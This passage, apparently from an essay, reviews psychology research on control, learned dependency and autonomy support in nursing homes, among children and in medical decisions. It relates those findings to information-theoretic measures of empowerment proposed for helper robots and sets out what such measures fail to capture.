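Langer and Rodin changed the residents' empowerment very little. If the second-floor residents could skip the film, they had two options and the fourth-floor residents had three, a difference of about 0.6 bits. Residents on both floors could already visit friends or rearrange their rooms. The talk mostly changed whether they thought of such things as theirs to decide. If it worked, it probably got people to use options they already had, a change that would show up in effective empowerment but not in channel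 capacity.

### When the visitors stopped coming

Richard Schulz (1976), in *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged*, gave some residents of a retirement home control over something new to them, visits from students. He divided 40 residents into four groups of ten, and students visited three of the groups for about two months. The first group chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted. The second group did not choose, but knew when the student would come. Students dropped in on the third group without warning, and the fourth had no visits.

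The first two groups ended up healthier and happier than the other two. There was no clear difference between those first two groups, even though a resident who could pick any of eight visit times would have had 3 bits of control over the timing and one who only knew the time would have had none. Predictability may have been enough because it let residents plan the rest of the day and look forward to the visit. That would fit Salge and Polani's point about unpredictable companions.

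In *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for up to 42 months after the visits ended. The two groups that had benefited declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two stayed about the same. The residents who had received surprise visits also lost their visitors, so losing company does not by itself explain the decline. The first two groups had come to expect something good and then lost it, which seems to have mattered.

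Each group started with ten people, so a few illnesses could have shifted these averages. Still, the contrast with the Connecticut nursing home is suggestive. Langer and Rodin encouraged residents to see themselves as responsible for their own lives, and the residents still had their rooms, friends and plants when the researchers left. In Schulz's experiment, the residents' control depended on a student whose visits ended. A measure of their empowerment with the visitor present would have risen during the visits, but it would not have predicted what happened after they ended.

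### Doing a puzzle for someone

In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested whether help can make a person less able, which neither experiment above did. They had 72 residents, whose average age was 78, work on a simple jigsaw puzzle and randomly assigned them to three groups. In practice sessions, one group got active help with the pieces and another got only spoken encouragement. The third group had no sessions. When the residents later tried a puzzle alone, the encouraged group did better than before, and the group that had been actively helped did worse.

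This study comes closest to the before-and-after test that would reveal dependence on an assistant. Lack of practice does not easily explain the result, since the helped residents had also spent time on puzzles. They may have concluded from the help that they weren't up to the task. However, the test covered one simple task over a short period, so it does not show that someone who gets help with dressing for a year will lose the ability to dress.

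Over many studies, which Margret Baltes reviewed in *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996), she and her colleagues observed what older people did during ordinary washing, dressing and meals and how the people around them responded. Staff usually responded at once when residents waited for help or asked for it, but usually took no notice when residents washed or dressed themselves. Baltes called this the dependency-support and independence-ignore script.

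Staff understandably follow the script, since buttoning a shirt for someone is quicker than watching them do it. But following it also teaches residents that needing help is a good way to get company. Baltes therefore saw this dependence as a way residents had learned to influence the staff, and disagreed with those who saw it as helplessness.

If a nurse comes whenever a resident waits and stays away whenever the resident gets dressed alone, the resident's choice determines what the nurse does, which is 1 bit of transfer empowerment from resident to nurse. A robot with the human-to-robot transfer reward that Salge and Polani proposed would score the full bit for following this nursing-home script, even as the person gradually stopped getting dressed alone.

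These observations alone cannot show that the staff's behaviour caused the dependence, because frailer residents need more help and get more. Baltes, Neumann and Zank tested this in 1994 by training staff to notice and encourage independent behaviour. After the training, staff supported independence more often and their residents did more for themselves, which suggests that at least some of the dependence was reversible.

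### Children who give up sooner

Parents take over for the same reasons as nurses, such as when the family is late and a child is slowly putting on a shoe. Leonard, Martinez and colleagues (2021) found in *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* that parents who took over more during a difficult puzzle described their children as less persistent. By itself, this could mean that parents step in because their children give up easily.

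The researchers therefore also ran experiments in which an adult worked on a puzzle with children aged four and five. For some children, the adult took over and finished the hard part. For others, the adult helped in other ways, such as teaching. All the children then tried a new, difficult task alone, and those whose puzzle the adult had taken over gave up sooner. Because the researchers chose the kind of help each child received, the children's temperaments cannot easily explain the difference.

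The experiments measured how long children kept trying, so they show a loss of effort, not skill. A child who stops after one minute could still have solved the task in three. That child's channel capacity would be unchanged if the calculation included every action the child could take, but effective empowerment would fall because the child no longer takes the actions that would solve the task. The experiments also tested children immediately after the help, and a single puzzle probably matters much less than what parents do every day.

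### How large the effects are

Most research on autonomy support is correlational. Researchers ask people how supportive their parents, teachers or managers are and compare the answers with the same people's motivation or well-being. *Pathways to Student Motivation*, a meta-analysis of 144 studies with more than 79,000 students, found that support from teachers and parents was related to students' motivation in similar ways, though the two varied a good deal in how strongly they predicted it.

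Bradshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, combined more than 200 studies and found a correlation of about 0.3 between parents' autonomy support and their children's well-being, so differences in one account for about 9 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation may overstate how much parents' support improves well-being, because happy children are easier to trust with decisions and a child in a good mood may describe the same parent more kindly.

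Experiments can rule out such explanations, but they usually test something narrower. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, combined 41 studies of what happens when people get a choice. Choice raised intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) by 0.30 standard deviations, so the average person with a choice is more motivated than about 62 percent of people without one. The effect was strongest when people made two to four choices in a row, so adding more choices did not keep adding motivation. Heitzig and Potham's model also favours a moderate number of options, though perhaps for a different reason.

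Helpers can learn to be more supportive of others' autonomy. Su and Reeve (2011) analysed 19 training programmes, mostly for people such as teachers, and found that the training increased trainees' support for autonomy by an average of 0.63 standard deviations. Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues (2021) examined the effects on recipients by combining 73 studies of health programmes based on self-determination theory. They found small to medium improvements in motivation and in behaviour such as exercise, and small improvements in physical and psychological health. These programmes usually support people's sense of competence and their relationships as well as their autonomy, so the gains can't be attributed to autonomy support alone.

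The experimental effects are thus real but modest, and much smaller than those at the nursing home in Connecticut.

### People who would rather not choose

Some psychologists object that autonomy is a Western ideal. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) gave word puzzles to children in San Francisco. Some children chose which puzzles to do, while others heard that the experimenter or their mother had chosen for them. The Anglo-American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, whereas the Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers had chosen.

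Defenders of self-determination theory reply that a person can rely on others and still be autonomous, because autonomy means acting in a way one endorses, not being independent of others. A child who trusts her mother's judgement, for example, may adopt her mother's choice as her own. The experiment offers some support for this reading, because the Asian American children responded differently when the experimenter, a stranger, made the choice.

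Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003) tested the distinction in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*. They asked students in South Korea, Turkey, Russia and the United States why they followed various cultural practices, some individualist and others collectivist. In all four countries, students who followed the practices for reasons they endorsed reported greater well-being than those who felt pressured. Bradshaw and colleagues likewise found that the link between parents' support and children's well-being was similar across cultures. These results are evidence against the claim that autonomy matters only in the West. They do not support the simpler idea that more choices are better for everyone, which the word-puzzle results contradict.

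Degner and Sloan (1992), in *Decision Making During Serious Illness*, asked 436 people with newly diagnosed cancer who should decide on their treatment, and 59 percent wanted their doctor to do it. Of the members of the public they asked, 64 percent thought they would want to decide for themselves if they got cancer. Healthy people designing a helper could easily overestimate how many decisions a sick person wants to make.

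Letting the doctor decide is compatible with autonomy if the patient really prefers it and can change their mind. Baltes made a similar argument about old age. Someone who takes an hour to dress may sensibly accept help to save their strength for seeing a friend. A carer who insisted on independence would be imposing the carer's own goal. Ryan and colleagues found that people were more willing to turn to someone for emotional support when that person respected their autonomy, which suggests that supporting autonomy can lead to more reliance.

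Severe impairment is a harder case, because encouragement is useless, or even cruel, when a person can't do the task. The usual answer is to help only with the parts the person can't do. *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) calls this scaffolding. An adult does whatever is beyond a child's ability so that the child can concentrate on the rest. Similarly, a carer might fasten the buttons but let the person choose the shirt. This works only if the carer judges the person's ability correctly. It also offers little when someone can no longer express a preference, and carers then have to rely on what they know of the person's earlier wishes.

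Emergencies leave no time for any of this. A parent whose toddler is running into traffic has to stop the child first and can explain afterwards. This is consistent with self-determination theory, which allows firm limits when reasons are given for them. But a busy morning can feel like an emergency to a carer, and the nurse who buttons the shirt is nearly always short of time.

### What bits do not capture

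An experimenter can count a person's available choices and test what they manage alone. Both measures have close counterparts in P's own empowerment, but felt volition does not. Suppose a mother tells her grown-up son that he may spend the holiday wherever he likes, but that she will be heartbroken if he does not come home. Another mother tells her son she would be happy either way. Each son can go home or stay away, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. Even if both go home, self-determination theory treats the two visits as different, because perhaps only the second son feels that he went freely.

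Effective empowerment would fall if the first son went home every year out of guilt, but it would fall just as far for a son who went every year because he loved it. Telling the two apart requires asking them why they go. Most of the meta-analyses draw on surveys that include this kind of question, but an assistant that observes only actions and their results cannot answer it.

The formal measures also leave out what people believe about a helper's motives. *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2024) examines the motives people infer from each kind of help. Nadler describes related experiments by Heilman and colleagues on what people infer about themselves. Women who learned they had been chosen as leaders because of their sex picked a less demanding task than women chosen on merit. The difference disappeared when the first group also heard that they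 were well qualified. Both groups had the same position and choice of tasks, so their channel capacity was the same throughout.

Such beliefs can determine whether help has any effect. Nadler notes that people sometimes go without help they need because asking for it would make them feel inferior. A helper that considered only how many options its offer would add could therefore expect a large gain from help that the person will refuse.
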